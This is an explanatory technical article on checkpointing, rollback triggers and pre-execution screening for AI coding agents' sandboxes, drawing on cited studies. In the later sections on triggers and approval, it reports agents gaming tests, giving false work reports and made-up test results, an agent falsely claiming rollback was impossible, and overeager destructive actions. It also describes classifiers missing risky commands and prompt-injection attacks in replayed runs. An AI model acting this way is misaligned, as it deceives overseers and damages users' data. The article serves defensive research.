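E2B's restores took about 230 times as long as DeltaBox's, and CubeSandbox's about 350 times as long. An average search had 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. At the speeds in the table, these add about 40 seconds of waiting with either E2B or CubeSandbox and about a third of a second with DeltaBox. When Dong and colleagues replayed 12 searches from start to finish, DeltaBox added at most 2% to the time that the model and its commands took, while E2B added 64% to 86% and CubeSandbox added 74% to 104%.

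These delays matter much less to a developer who wants to protect two days of work. An agent that makes 200 tool calls, with a whole-machine checkpoint after each, would spend about three and a half minutes on checkpoints at E2B's speed. With one checkpoint every ten minutes, checkpointing would take less than 0.2% of the working time. Restores are rare in this kind of work, and half a second is an acceptable wait to recover from a wiped disk.

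The timings don't show that storing checkpoints outside the guest is slow in itself. Dong and colleagues report that E2B and CubeSandbox spend most of a restore waiting for the agent in the resumed machine to respond, and that file-system work accounts for at most 11% of the time in the whole-machine systems. DeltaBox is faster mainly because it never stops the guest. A host that saved only the virtual disk would avoid much of the delay, but every program in the guest would have to restart after a rollback.

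A system could also use both kinds of checkpoint. DeltaBox's rollbacks could undo failed attempts within the guest, while the host took a snapshot of the whole machine every ten minutes. If a command then destroyed the disk, the agent would lose the fast checkpoints and at most ten minutes of work. Dong and colleagues don't test this combination, but DeltaBox already runs on Firecracker, which can save whole machines. Each host snapshot would be larger, though, because it would also have to include DeltaBox's own layers and templates.

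### Running out of space

An agent with no access to the recovery store can still fill it, because changes inside the sandbox cause copy-on-write to store new data outside it. A whole-disk overwrite changes every block, so no single command can use more space. The effect of running out of space depends on which data the store receives.

Suppose a larger sandbox has a 40 GB virtual disk and a recovery store with 25 GB free. The agent overwrites the whole disk with nonzero data at 500 MB per second.

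#### Copying old blocks aside

An ordinary LVM snapshot leaves the live data where it is. Before a chunk of the disk changes for the first time, the kernel copies its old contents into the store. To read the snapshot, the kernel combines those saved chunks with the unchanged parts of the live disk. The snapshot therefore depends on the kernel saving every chunk before it changes.

After about 25 GB of overwriting, the store is full. The kernel can't save the next chunk, so it marks the snapshot as invalid and lets the guest keep writing. At full speed, the guest destroys the remaining 15 GB in another 30 seconds. The live disk and the snapshot are now both unusable, even though the guest never had permission to access the snapshot.

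Kergon (2011), in *DM_snapshot_cow filesystem (dmsetup create snapshot)*, explains why the kernel invalidates the whole snapshot. Otherwise, later changes to the live disk would appear in the snapshot, producing a "nonsensical hybrid" of old and new data with no record of which parts were wrong. This could be worse than having no snapshot, because someone might restore it and trust the contents. Once the snapshot is invalidated, rollback no longer works. Red Hat's *Why do I get I/O errors when my LVM snapshot reaches 100%* describes a system that would not merge an invalidated snapshot back into its volume.

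Some of the old data still exists when the snapshot fails. The store holds the first 25 GB, and the live disk still has the other 15 GB if somebody stops the guest at that moment. Kergon mentions code for seeing what a person can recover from an invalid snapshot, but recovery is a poor thing to rely on with half a minute to react.

LVM can enlarge a store automatically when its free space falls below a threshold, according to a technical note in Red Hat Bugzilla. This helps only if LVM has spare space and adds it before the store fills. If a monitor checks every ten seconds, an overwrite at 500 MB per second writes 5 GB between checks. A comment on another Red Hat Bugzilla report describes the same problem with a program that re-encrypts a disk at more than 256 MB per second. It adds that LVM's newer "thin" snapshots wait for space, while ordinary ones fail immediately.

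The safe choice is a store large enough to hold every chunk. According to the comment, each chunk also needs around 16 bytes for record-keeping. With the 8 KiB chunks in the kernel documentation's example, a 40 GB disk has about 4.9 million chunks and needs about 78 MB for records, so a 40.1 GB store couldn't overflow. But the kernel saves old data separately for each ordinary snapshot of a volume. Ten snapshots would need ten such stores, or about 400 GB, and the first change to a chunk would require ten copies.

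#### Redirecting new writes

An overlay instead leaves the old data in the base and writes the new data to the store. Once the overwrite fills the free 25 GB, there is no room for the guest's next write, but the base is intact.

By default, QEMU pauses the guest when the host's disk is full and reports other write errors to the guest. The overwrite therefore stops after about 50 seconds, with 15 GB still to write. The host can then discard the overlay to free the 25 GB and restart the machine from the base. Ten stacked checkpoints don't multiply the space needed as ten ordinary LVM snapshots do, because only the top overlay grows.

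| | Old blocks copied aside | New writes redirected |
|---|---|---|
| What fills the store | The disk's earlier contents | The agent's new data |
| When 25 GB is full | The snapshot becomes invalid and the overwrite continues | The guest pauses |
| What the host has left | A ruined disk and an unusable snapshot | The intact base and a partly overwritten overlay |

QEMU didn't always pause a virtual machine by default when the host's disk was full. In Launchpad's *kvm destroys images when host disk is full*, a user on Ubuntu 8.10 reported losing a virtual machine's current state along with the snapshots they had made as a fallback. The snapshots were in the same image file as the live disk, and the file became unusable after the host ran out of space. Liguori (2009), in *Change default werror semantics from "report" to "enospc"*, changed the default, arguing that stopping the machine was at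 least better than undefined behaviour in the guest.

Blake (2015) notes in *Disk space exhaustion* that QEMU can send an event when it pauses a guest, so that management software can react. Normally, the software should find more space and resume the guest. It shouldn't do so after a mistaken overwrite, because the guest is still in the middle of `dd` and resuming lets the command finish. The base would still survive, but any undamaged recent work in the last 15 GB of the disk wouldn't.

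Resuming hasn't always worked either. In *qcow2 problem*, chenxg (2015) reported that a guest paused without any message when the host's disk filled up. After someone freed space and resumed it, the guest received input/output errors and QEMU later crashed. This is one report about old software, and a host that plans to discard the overlay doesn't need the guest to resume.

The harness can't distinguish a paused guest from a dead relay or a slow command. If several sandboxes keep their overlays on the same host disk, one agent's overwrite can fill the disk and also pause the others when they need more space. Limiting the size of each sandbox's overlay would contain the problem, and the host should keep its own logs and the harness's session log on a different disk.

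Overwriting a disk can take less space than the disk's full size. QEMU can be set to detect all-zero writes and store them more compactly, so wiping a disk with zeros may add little to the overlay. Ordinary work can also fill a store, though more slowly. If each of ten checkpoints is followed by a build that writes 3 GB, the overlays need 30 GB in total.

#### One kernel feature, both results

Whether a full store ruins the checkpoint depends on which volume the guest uses as its disk, not on the choice between LVM and QEMU. The kernel's snapshots are writable, so a host can give the guest either the original volume or the snapshot. If the guest writes to the original, the store receives the old data, and a full store ruins the checkpoint. If the guest writes to the snapshot, the store receives the new data and the original stays unchanged. A full store then disables the snapshot the guest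 is running on, and the guest's programs start to fail with input/output errors, but the host can still go back to the original.

For an agent's sandbox, giving the guest the snapshot is clearly better, because when space runs out, the state the agent is changing fails rather than the checkpoint. The drawback is that a harmless build that writes too much will also stop the machine. With the opposite arrangement, the build would finish normally, but the developer might not learn that the checkpoint was gone until the web shop next needed it.

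## How does the system know that it must roll back?

A checkpoint on the host can survive a command that wipes the web shop's disk, but it stays unused until a person or program decides that something is wrong and starts a rollback. After the mistaken overwrite at 10:20, `dd` returns success, the harness passes this result to the agent, and the agent moves on to its next task. If the guest keeps running on what it has in memory, the host keeps saving scheduled checkpoints of the ruined disk and deleting the oldest ones to make room, eventually including the intact copy from 10:00.

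### Rolling back on an error code

The simplest trigger for a rollback is the command's exit code, which is zero for success and another number for failure. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that relies on exit codes and treats each command as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect either completely or not at all.

The sandbox first sorts commands into three classes. Read-only commands such as `ls` run freely. The sandbox blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /` and `mkfs`, which formats a disk. Other commands that change something, such as `pip install`, go through these steps:

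1. The sandbox copies the workspace.
2. It runs the command.
3. If the exit code isn't zero, it restores the copy and tells the agent that it has rolled back the state.
4. If the exit code is zero, it discards the copy and returns the command's output.

This works well for half-finished operations. If a package installation fails midway, the restore removes whatever it had already written.

A transaction that rolls back when a command returns a nonzero exit code protects against partial changes, but not against a mistaken deletion that succeeds. Suppose the agent means to delete `build` but runs `rm -rf src`. The exit code is zero because `rm` deleted the directory it was given, so the sandbox accepts the deletion and discards the snapshot, which held a complete copy of the source code from seconds earlier.

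Exit codes can also trigger needless rollbacks. A build that compiles 400 files and fails on the next would lose all 400 results. A test runner normally returns a non-zero code when a test fails. In Yan's published algorithm, the agent then receives only the rollback message, so it might not learn which test failed.

Combined commands can also hide errors, because the shell normally returns the exit code of the last command in a sequence. For example, `rm -rf src; echo done` returns zero whether or not the deletion worked. A very broad deletion is more likely to return an error. In a Linux container, `rm -rf /*` usually fails on some files that the kernel supplies, but by then it may have deleted programs that the rollback needs.

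Yan's prototype makes its snapshots with `shutil`, Python's file-copying module. The agent runs in a container on a ZFS volume, but Yan leaves ZFS's own snapshots for future work and doesn't say where the prototype keeps its copies. If the agent can write there, a broad deletion could remove the snapshot before the sandbox reads the exit code. Python's copying functions also don't preserve a file's owner, so restoring a copy wouldn't reliably reverse a recursive `chown`.

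### Yan's evidence

Yan reports 20 attempts in each of four categories. The sandbox ran every read-only command, blocked every listed destructive one, rolled back every failure and kept every valid change.

Twenty successes in 20 attempts don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If the attempts were independent, a sandbox that failed 14% of the time would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049). The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 14% for each category.

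The 80 attempts probably weren't independent. The tests used ten scenarios in all, so many must have been repeats. Repeating a command from the same starting state mostly tests whether the software behaves consistently. If the 20 attempts in a category amounted to three distinct cases, the upper bound would be 63%.

The larger gap is that no category covers a command that passes the filter, destroys something and returns zero. The algorithm would never roll back the damage from such a command, and more attempts in the existing categories wouldn't reveal this failure.

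The timing figures are also inconsistent. A `pip install` took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. The difference of 1.82 seconds is an overhead of about 39%, but Yan reports 14.5%. For 1.82 seconds to be a 14.5% overhead, the baseline would have to be about 12.6 seconds, a figure that doesn't appear in the paper.

Yan attributes most of the delay to copying the 250 MB workspace. At the same speed, copying the web shop's full 20 GiB disk would take about two and a half minutes before each command. Copy-on-write snapshots would avoid most of that delay, but they wouldn't fix how the system decides when to roll back.

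### Judging what the command changed

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that also takes a snapshot before each command but bases the decision to roll back on the command's effects. Caper runs the command in a container with the network off, records the command's requests to the kernel, and compares the files before and after. A second language model receives a short report of the effects and compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

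In one test, the user asks for a database migration with `make migrate`. The command runs the migration script but also drops three tables, which isn't clear from its name. Caper's report shows the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the second model blocks the command. The agent then backs up the database and runs only the migration script.

Telling the agent why a rollback happened is also useful. Yan observed that small models sometimes kept retrying a command after the sandbox blocked it, and an agent that learns only that a rollback happened could get stuck in the same way.

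Wu and colleagues tested Caper and YoloFS on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked for also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. YoloFS, a file system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what changed, but leaves the agent to decide whether to roll back. The harm remained at the end of 35.3% of the runs with YoloFS and 7.8% of the runs with Caper.

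The agent never rolled back in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Only three of the 66 runs in which it did roll back ended in harm. The snapshots were available throughout, so most of the harm came from the agent's failure to use them.

Zhong and colleagues had better results in their own test, where agents undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the agents mistook the damage for part of the task. YoloFS holds all changes for the user's approval at the end of the session, so a careful user could still have rejected the harmful ones.

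Only part of Caper's advantage comes from having an outside judge. Its second model differed from the agent's, and when Wu and colleagues replaced that second model with a weaker one, 33.3% of the runs ended in harm despite the reports. The median approval also took 3.2 seconds, so an agent that runs 200 commands would spend nearly 11 minutes waiting.

Caper blocked only 1% of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, and each false alarm does little harm because the rollback reverses only one command. But once the second model approves a command, Caper discards the snapshot, as Yan's sandbox does. If the agent makes a plausible change to the price table that later turns out to be wrong, undoing it requires another checkpoint.

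### What the host can check

The host can look for damage without asking the agent. A common method is a health check, such as a request for the shop's home page every minute. This detects a crashed server, but it can miss the agent's deletion of the source files, because a running server may keep its code in memory and still serve the page normally.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) measured how much such signals miss. Seven models were given tasks in a storage service spread over several sites, including deleting a file from every site. A program outside the agent's session checked the sites every three seconds for up to 30 seconds. In 16 of 56 deletions, it did not confirm within that time that the file was gone from every site.

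The agents reported 12 of those 16 as complete. Monitoring for failed calls and unhealthy components missed 11, and checking the storage once, at the time of the agent's report, missed nine. A language model that read the agent's transcript accepted none of the failures, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. A system that rolled back whenever this model did not accept a deletion would have undone all 40.

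These failures are the reverse of an accidental deletion, because files that should have been deleted were still there. In both cases, a successful call and a healthy server reveal little about the data. Orzechowski and colleagues' checker read the data and compared it with a condition the operator had set in advance. They point out that it guarantees only what the condition covers.

For the web shop, the conditions could be that every file in the last Git commit still exists and that the orders table has at least as many rows as before. These would catch the deletion of `src` but not a halved price. They would also fail if the agent removed a source file for a good reason, so the operator has to update them as the task changes.

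Checks like these can run on little computing power. With 100 conditions open at once, Orzechowski and colleagues' checker used a third of one processor core. A check can also compare the system before and after a change instead of requiring a fixed condition. STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs cloud services, undoes a change if the service's state gets worse.

#### File counts, checksums and disk growth

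Comparing file counts is a quick way to detect a large deletion. If the project had 4,000 files at the last checkpoint and now has 900, something has probably gone wrong. But a routine clean-up can delete thousands of build files, so the host should count source files, build output and uploaded images separately. Comparing counts also won't detect a program that replaces each file's contents with a placeholder.

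A checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents, detects that kind of change. It doesn't show whether the change was intended, and the agent's job is to change files. Checksums are therefore most useful for data that should stay the same, such as old invoices. Computing them for the full 20 GiB disk would require reading all of it, which would take 43 seconds at 500 MB per second, too long to do after every command.

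The host should use its own programs to run these comparisons on a snapshot. A check inside the guest could read an old copy from memory or fail because the agent has deleted the program that performs it.

The host can also monitor how fast the overlay grows. If a typical step adds about 1 MiB and the overlay grows by 5 GB in ten seconds, the host can pause the guest before a command overwrites the rest of the disk. A large download could look similar, so the host should check the cause before rolling back. This signal misses most deletions, which write very little.

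#### Loss of contact

The system can also roll back when the guest stops replying, but a slow command looks much like a failed relay. A rule that rolls back after five minutes without a reply could interrupt a twenty-minute build that is running normally.

Before rolling back, the host can check through the hypervisor whether the guest is paused and, if it isn't, restart it. A restart keeps the files on the disk. If the guest doesn't start again, the case for a rollback is much stronger.

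*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes one setup in which the harness required progress markers from the model and ended the run when one was missing. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. Most of the stopped runs had simply not finished, so a missing report on its own is poor evidence of damage.

### Tests and the agent's own report

A project's tests are an obvious trigger because they already exist. If they passed at 10:00 and fail at 10:20, the agent has probably broken something. But developers write tests to check code, so the web shop's tests could all pass even after the agent has deleted every customer's uploaded photos.

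*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes several reports that were wrong even though tests had passed. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had pushed its work to the wrong repository. In another, two tests of a database migration passed even though the code skipped some required indexes.

The agent can also change the tests. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that rewrote a test's expected result instead of fixing the program. Some test runners report success when they find no tests, so deleting the tests could look like an improvement. A copy of the tests outside the agent's reach would prevent both problems.

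The timing of a check matters too. The benchmark paper *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a variant of one task in which an outside process broke the database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a write that happened to succeed between two faults. Separate checks of the outcome caught all 11 false reports. The setup was artificial, but an agent could make the same mistake with a service that starts normally and crashes a minute later.

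The agent's own report is the weakest of these triggers. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and recognised the harm in 21%. In the other 11%, it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. Public reports aren't a representative sample, and they probably leave out cases in which an agent quietly repaired its own mistake.

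Even an honest report can omit what a supervisor needs. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tested a model on the same questions about a task, once with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports, and once with the full record of the run. The measured gap between the two was 40.7 percentage points. A rollback system should therefore read the record of commands and results directly.

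An agent can also discourage a rollback that would have worked. In 2025, Replit's agent told a user that a rollback was impossible when it wasn't. If the agent has destroyed the relay or its own harness, its report may never arrive. An agent's request to roll back is worth acting on, but its silence or reassurance shouldn't prevent a rollback.

Checks can also come from past failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes outside checks that caught 60% of failed runs, or 96% with added coverage checks. Rolling those runs back and retrying them with the most effective repair instructions raised success from 52% to 73% over 120 tasks, without breaking any correct run. The researchers wrote the checks after looking at failures from the same runs, which biases the result upward, but the checks also caught all 110 failures of a second model on the same tasks.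 This is good evidence that checks can catch recurring mistakes, but little evidence that they can catch kinds of damage nobody has seen before.

### How long the damage can go unnoticed

The detection delay, the time between the damage and its discovery, determines how far back the checkpoints must reach. Suppose the host saves a checkpoint every three minutes and keeps the latest 20. The oldest is 57 to 60 minutes old. If the agent corrupts the price table at 11:00 and a customer complains at 12:30, all 20 checkpoints contain the corrupted table. The host would have needed 31 checkpoints to be sure of having a clean one.

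In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed. Most of the unnoticed cases were silent leaks of credentials. The share of unnoticed damage could be higher in ordinary use, because people don't report damage they haven't found.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost when somebody notices the damage at once, but they also shorten the retention window if the system keeps the same number of checkpoints. The table shows this for 20 checkpoints, assuming that the delay before somebody notices averages 30 minutes and follows an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare.

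| Interval | Average work lost if noticed at once | Guaranteed reach | Chance that every checkpoint is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 19 minutes | Up to 53% |
| 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 57 minutes | Up to 15% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 190 minutes | Up to 0.2% |

The real distribution probably has more very long delays, for example when only a customer would notice the damage, so the last figure is optimistic.

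Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, analysed this trade-off for supercomputers, where a fault can corrupt a calculation unnoticed. Under a standard rule called Young's formula, the interval between checkpoints that wastes the least time is roughly √(2*C*μ), where *C* is the time a checkpoint takes and *μ* is the average time between errors. Aupy and colleagues showed that the detection delay barely affects this interval, because every error wastes the work done during the delay, however often the system saves. The delay does affect how many checkpoints the system must keep.

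Suppose the web shop's agent damages something once every 50 working hours. With whole-machine checkpoints that take 1.07 seconds, about what Dong and colleagues measured for E2B, the formula gives an interval of about ten minutes. With DeltaBox's 11-millisecond checkpoints, it gives about one minute. If the shop switched to DeltaBox and followed the formula, 20 checkpoints would reach back about 20 minutes instead of over three hours.

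Aupy and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated ten-day calculation that kept three checkpoints. When each checkpoint took ten minutes, the risk of an error going undetected until all three contained it was about 1 in 2,600. With checkpoints ten times faster and the interval shortened to match, the risk rose to about 1 in 2. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 required an interval of nearly two hours.

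Saving a checkpoint after every command can shorten the window much further. If the agent runs a command every ten seconds, 20 checkpoints cover just over three minutes. An agent that notices something odd may run 20 commands to investigate, and the resulting checkpoints push out the last clean one. To prevent this, the host can skip checkpoints when nothing has changed and stop deleting old ones as soon as any check fails.

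Spacing checkpoints unevenly also helps, and Aupy and colleagues suggest studying it. The host could keep ten checkpoints three minutes apart, six an hour apart and four a day apart. These 20 would reach back several days. If damage was noticed after 90 minutes, the newest clean checkpoint would be at most about two and a half hours old.

### When the checkpoint already contains the damage

The newest checkpoint isn't always safe to restore. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) describes an error that occurs just before a save and that the system detects just after it. The new checkpoint contains the error, so the system has to return to the one before. Keeping two checkpoints is enough if the detection delay is never longer than the interval between checkpoints. That may be true of a command that fails immediately, but not of a corrupted price table, which can go unnoticed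 for longer.

If detection takes longer, any number of checkpoints may contain the error. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) notes that the error then reappears after each restart, and the system may need several attempts to find a clean state. Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which starts with the middle checkpoint and halves the range each time. For 20 checkpoints, the host needs at most five checks. The method requires a reliable way to recognise the damage, and it can give the wrong answer if the damage comes and goes.

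A checkpoint can also look clean but contain the cause of the damage. Suppose the agent writes a faulty clean-up script at 10:05 and runs it at 10:20, deleting files it should have kept. Restoring the 10:15 checkpoint brings back the files but also the script, which the agent may run again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses a language model to choose a checkpoint from before the mistaken step, but not so early that sound work is lost.

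Checking the state just before saving it makes the choice easier. In Aupy and colleagues' analysis, a system that does this and keeps the verified checkpoint always has a good state to return to. This assumes that the check finds every error. If the web shop's check doesn't cover customer photos, the host could mark a checkpoint with missing photos as verified and then delete the older checkpoints that still had them. Keeping some older checkpoints even after newer ones pass would be safer.

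Repairing damage is sometimes better than rolling back. One open question listed in *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) is when a system should roll back and when it should let the agent make repairs. A failed command may only mean that the agent skipped a preparatory step, and fixing that takes less work than returning to an earlier state. Repair is riskier if nobody knows how far the damage extends or if the agent's tools are broken.

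Late detection also increases the work lost in a rollback. If the agent corrupts the price table at 11:00 and the developer notices at 12:30, a full rollback to the last clean checkpoint, taken at 10:57, discards 93 minutes of changes, including new orders and good code. The host should therefore save the damaged state before it rolls back, and exempt that copy from automatic deletion. The developer can then restore the machine to 10:57 and copy the good work back, or keep the current machine and take only the old price table from the checkpoint.

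## Can dangerous commands be recognised before they run?

A rollback can't recall an email, and it helps with other damage only if somebody notices in time. Many systems therefore try to catch a dangerous command before it runs. They use lists of forbidden commands, parsers, rules for each tool, a second language model or a person's approval. All of these methods depend on predicting what a command will do, usually from little more than its text.

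### Why the text is weak evidence

Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the `build` directory, but in another the same command deletes the source code and the Git history, because its effect depends on the Makefile, the file of instructions that `make` follows.

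A command's target can also depend on a variable, the current directory or a link. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases. The model had tried to overwrite the variable `HOME`, which normally holds the path of the home directory, but wiped the directory itself.

There are also many ordinary ways to delete the same files. An agent might use `rm`, `find`, `git clean`, a line of Python, or a synchronisation tool that makes one folder match another, and it may choose any of them for convenience rather than to get around a rule. Commands that look dangerous are often harmless, since developers run `rm -rf build` many times a day.

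### Lists, parsers and rules by tool

A list of forbidden commands, like the one in Yan's sandbox, stops the mistakes its author thought of. It misses a deletion inside a script, and it can block a harmless command that only mentions a forbidden one, such as a search for `mkfs` in the project's documentation.

A parser does better because it separates a command into programs, options and paths. But *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a single parser can't serve for both approving and refusing. Approving a command safely requires reading every character exactly as the shell will, while refusing dangerous commands requires catching anything that might be harmful, including text the parser can't fully interpret. A system can approve only the small set of forms it interprets completely and ask the user about everything else, but this produces more prompts for odd but harmless commands.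 Or it can block a list of unsafe forms, but this lets through any that the list misses. The paper favours the stricter approach but admits that its own harness doesn't yet achieve it.

Rules based on the tool are simpler for users to write, but they are easy to make too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow every command that starts with `python` or `node`. Because those programs run whatever code they receive, such rules in practice allow almost any command.

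Wu and colleagues tested CARE, which uses rules to check a command's syntax and paths and refers unclear cases to a language model. On their 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool, 69.6% of runs ended in harm with CARE and 71.6% without any approval step, a difference of two tasks.

### A second model as judge

A language model can judge a command in light of the user's request, which a fixed rule can't do, but it can't check the contents of a script it hasn't been shown. Wu and colleagues tested this by pairing each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless version that had the same request and command but a safe tool. TS-Guard, a model trained to judge tool calls, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the harmless versions, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between the two groups.

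They also varied the information given to the judge in their own system, Caper. Caper observes a command's effects by running the command in a container it can roll back.

| What the judge sees | Dangerous runs that end in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
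| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without observed effects, the judge reduced harm mainly by blocking many commands. Predicting the effects from the code reduced harm further, but the judge was then too uncertain to approve the safe versions. Only a trial run solved both problems. Wu and colleagues ran each task once, so small differences in the table mean little, but the drop from 61.8% to about 1% is too large to be noise.

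Rolling back a trial run can't undo a request that has reached an outside service, so Caper keeps the network off. A single run also may not show what a command will do later. A script that deletes files older than 30 days may delete nothing today but remove the web shop's invoices next month.

The most widely used judge of this kind is probably Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic built it partly in response to incidents it had logged in which agents took more initiative than the user intended, such as one that attempted migrations against a production database. In Anthropic's early tests, as summarised by the website gu-log (2026), a quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. A second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about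 half of all sessions with 200 calls would include a false alarm. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

A harder test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test using 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or restarting services. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%. The reported rates imply that the classifier checked and approved 64 of these, and that the other 51 never reached it. According to Wu and colleagues, auto mode at the time let edits to project files bypass the classifier. The two tests are compatible, because when a request doesn't say which branches are stale, judging a command requires inferring the user's intention as well as the command's effect.

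A strict judge can also block legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting and 18 in its strictest. Fourteen of the 18 were blocked by a classifier trained to spot malicious instructions in text, which misclassified ordinary file writes, deletions and emails as attacks.

### Human approval

People know what they want from a task, but they pay less attention to each permission prompt as they see more of them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are presumably safe, so the company also tested how people respond to dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's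 classifier blocked 89% of them.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The testers had no work of their own at stake, and the developer of auto mode designed the study. Its commands also looked dangerous, so it provides little evidence about commands that look routine, such as `make clean`. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

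Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to review more carefully when they get few requests and can understand them, so human review may be more useful for plans than for individual commands.

### Reversibility Classes

Another approach is to ask what could be undone if a call succeeds, instead of whether it looks dangerous. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five levels, called Reversibility Classes. The examples in the table come from the paper's registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers.

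| Level | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
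| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes lined up for the next Git commit | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Running a query that changes a database | Never act alone |

An action can be R1 only if it meets three requirements for exact restoration:

1. The system has recorded the whole earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
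2. The agent, or whoever else is acting, can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The last requirement is stricter than its counterpart in the five conditions for recovery, because it fails as soon as an outsider has seen the change. For example, people who have read a public message still know what it said after it is deleted.

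The classifier looks up each tool in the registry and treats an unknown tool as R4. Rules about a call's arguments can lower the level, but only if the arguments match a form that the rule recognises. Beginning with `SELECT`, the usual word for reading data, isn't enough for a query to qualify, because the query can still call a function that changes something. An operator can also lower an action to R1 by arranging a copy first, but the action returns to its original level if the system can't confirm the copy. The operator has to provide the copying and restoring, because the classifier does neither.

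Of the 536 tools, 333 are R0, 31 are R1, 18 are R2, 39 are R3 and 115 are R4, so more than half of the tools that can change anything are in the irreversible class. MCP tools often come with safety hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these don't indicate whether an action can be compensated. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own levels, 118 of the results differed from the levels in the registry.

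#### The replay

Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate based on these levels by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks. They counted each point at which the gate would have required approval, without rerunning the agent. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. These attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

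Their session guard records whether the agent has read data. Once it has, the guard raises to R4 any later call that could send information out, unless the operator has allowed the destination. The guard would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 runs. A simple rule that allows reads and requires approval for writes would have done so in 18 of them. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard produced 1,904 approval points and the simple rule produced 1,895.

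All 11 extra cases depend on how the guard treats web pages. A request for a page can carry data in its address, so the guard counts fetching one as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching as ordinary reading, the guard also caught 18. The extra cases are therefore evidence about leaks rather than destroyed data. Either rule would also have burdened users heavily, since about 85% of the attack-free runs that had originally succeeded would have stopped at least once for approval.

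#### Whether the labels are right

The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules. To check the labels themselves, Sufi, one of the two coauthors, reviewed 150 tools with the help of an AI system and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the registry's for only 75 tools and were higher for 67 and lower for six. He made 139 of the ratings by approving the AI's proposals in batches, so even the matches don't independently confirm the labels.

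The disagreement was greatest at R1, where a mistake would matter most because the agent can make R1 changes without asking. Of the 31 tools the registry lists as R1, the review put only one at that level, with 15 at R2, ten at R3 and five at R4. Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change, which the definitions leave partly open.

#### What happened when they tried to undo things

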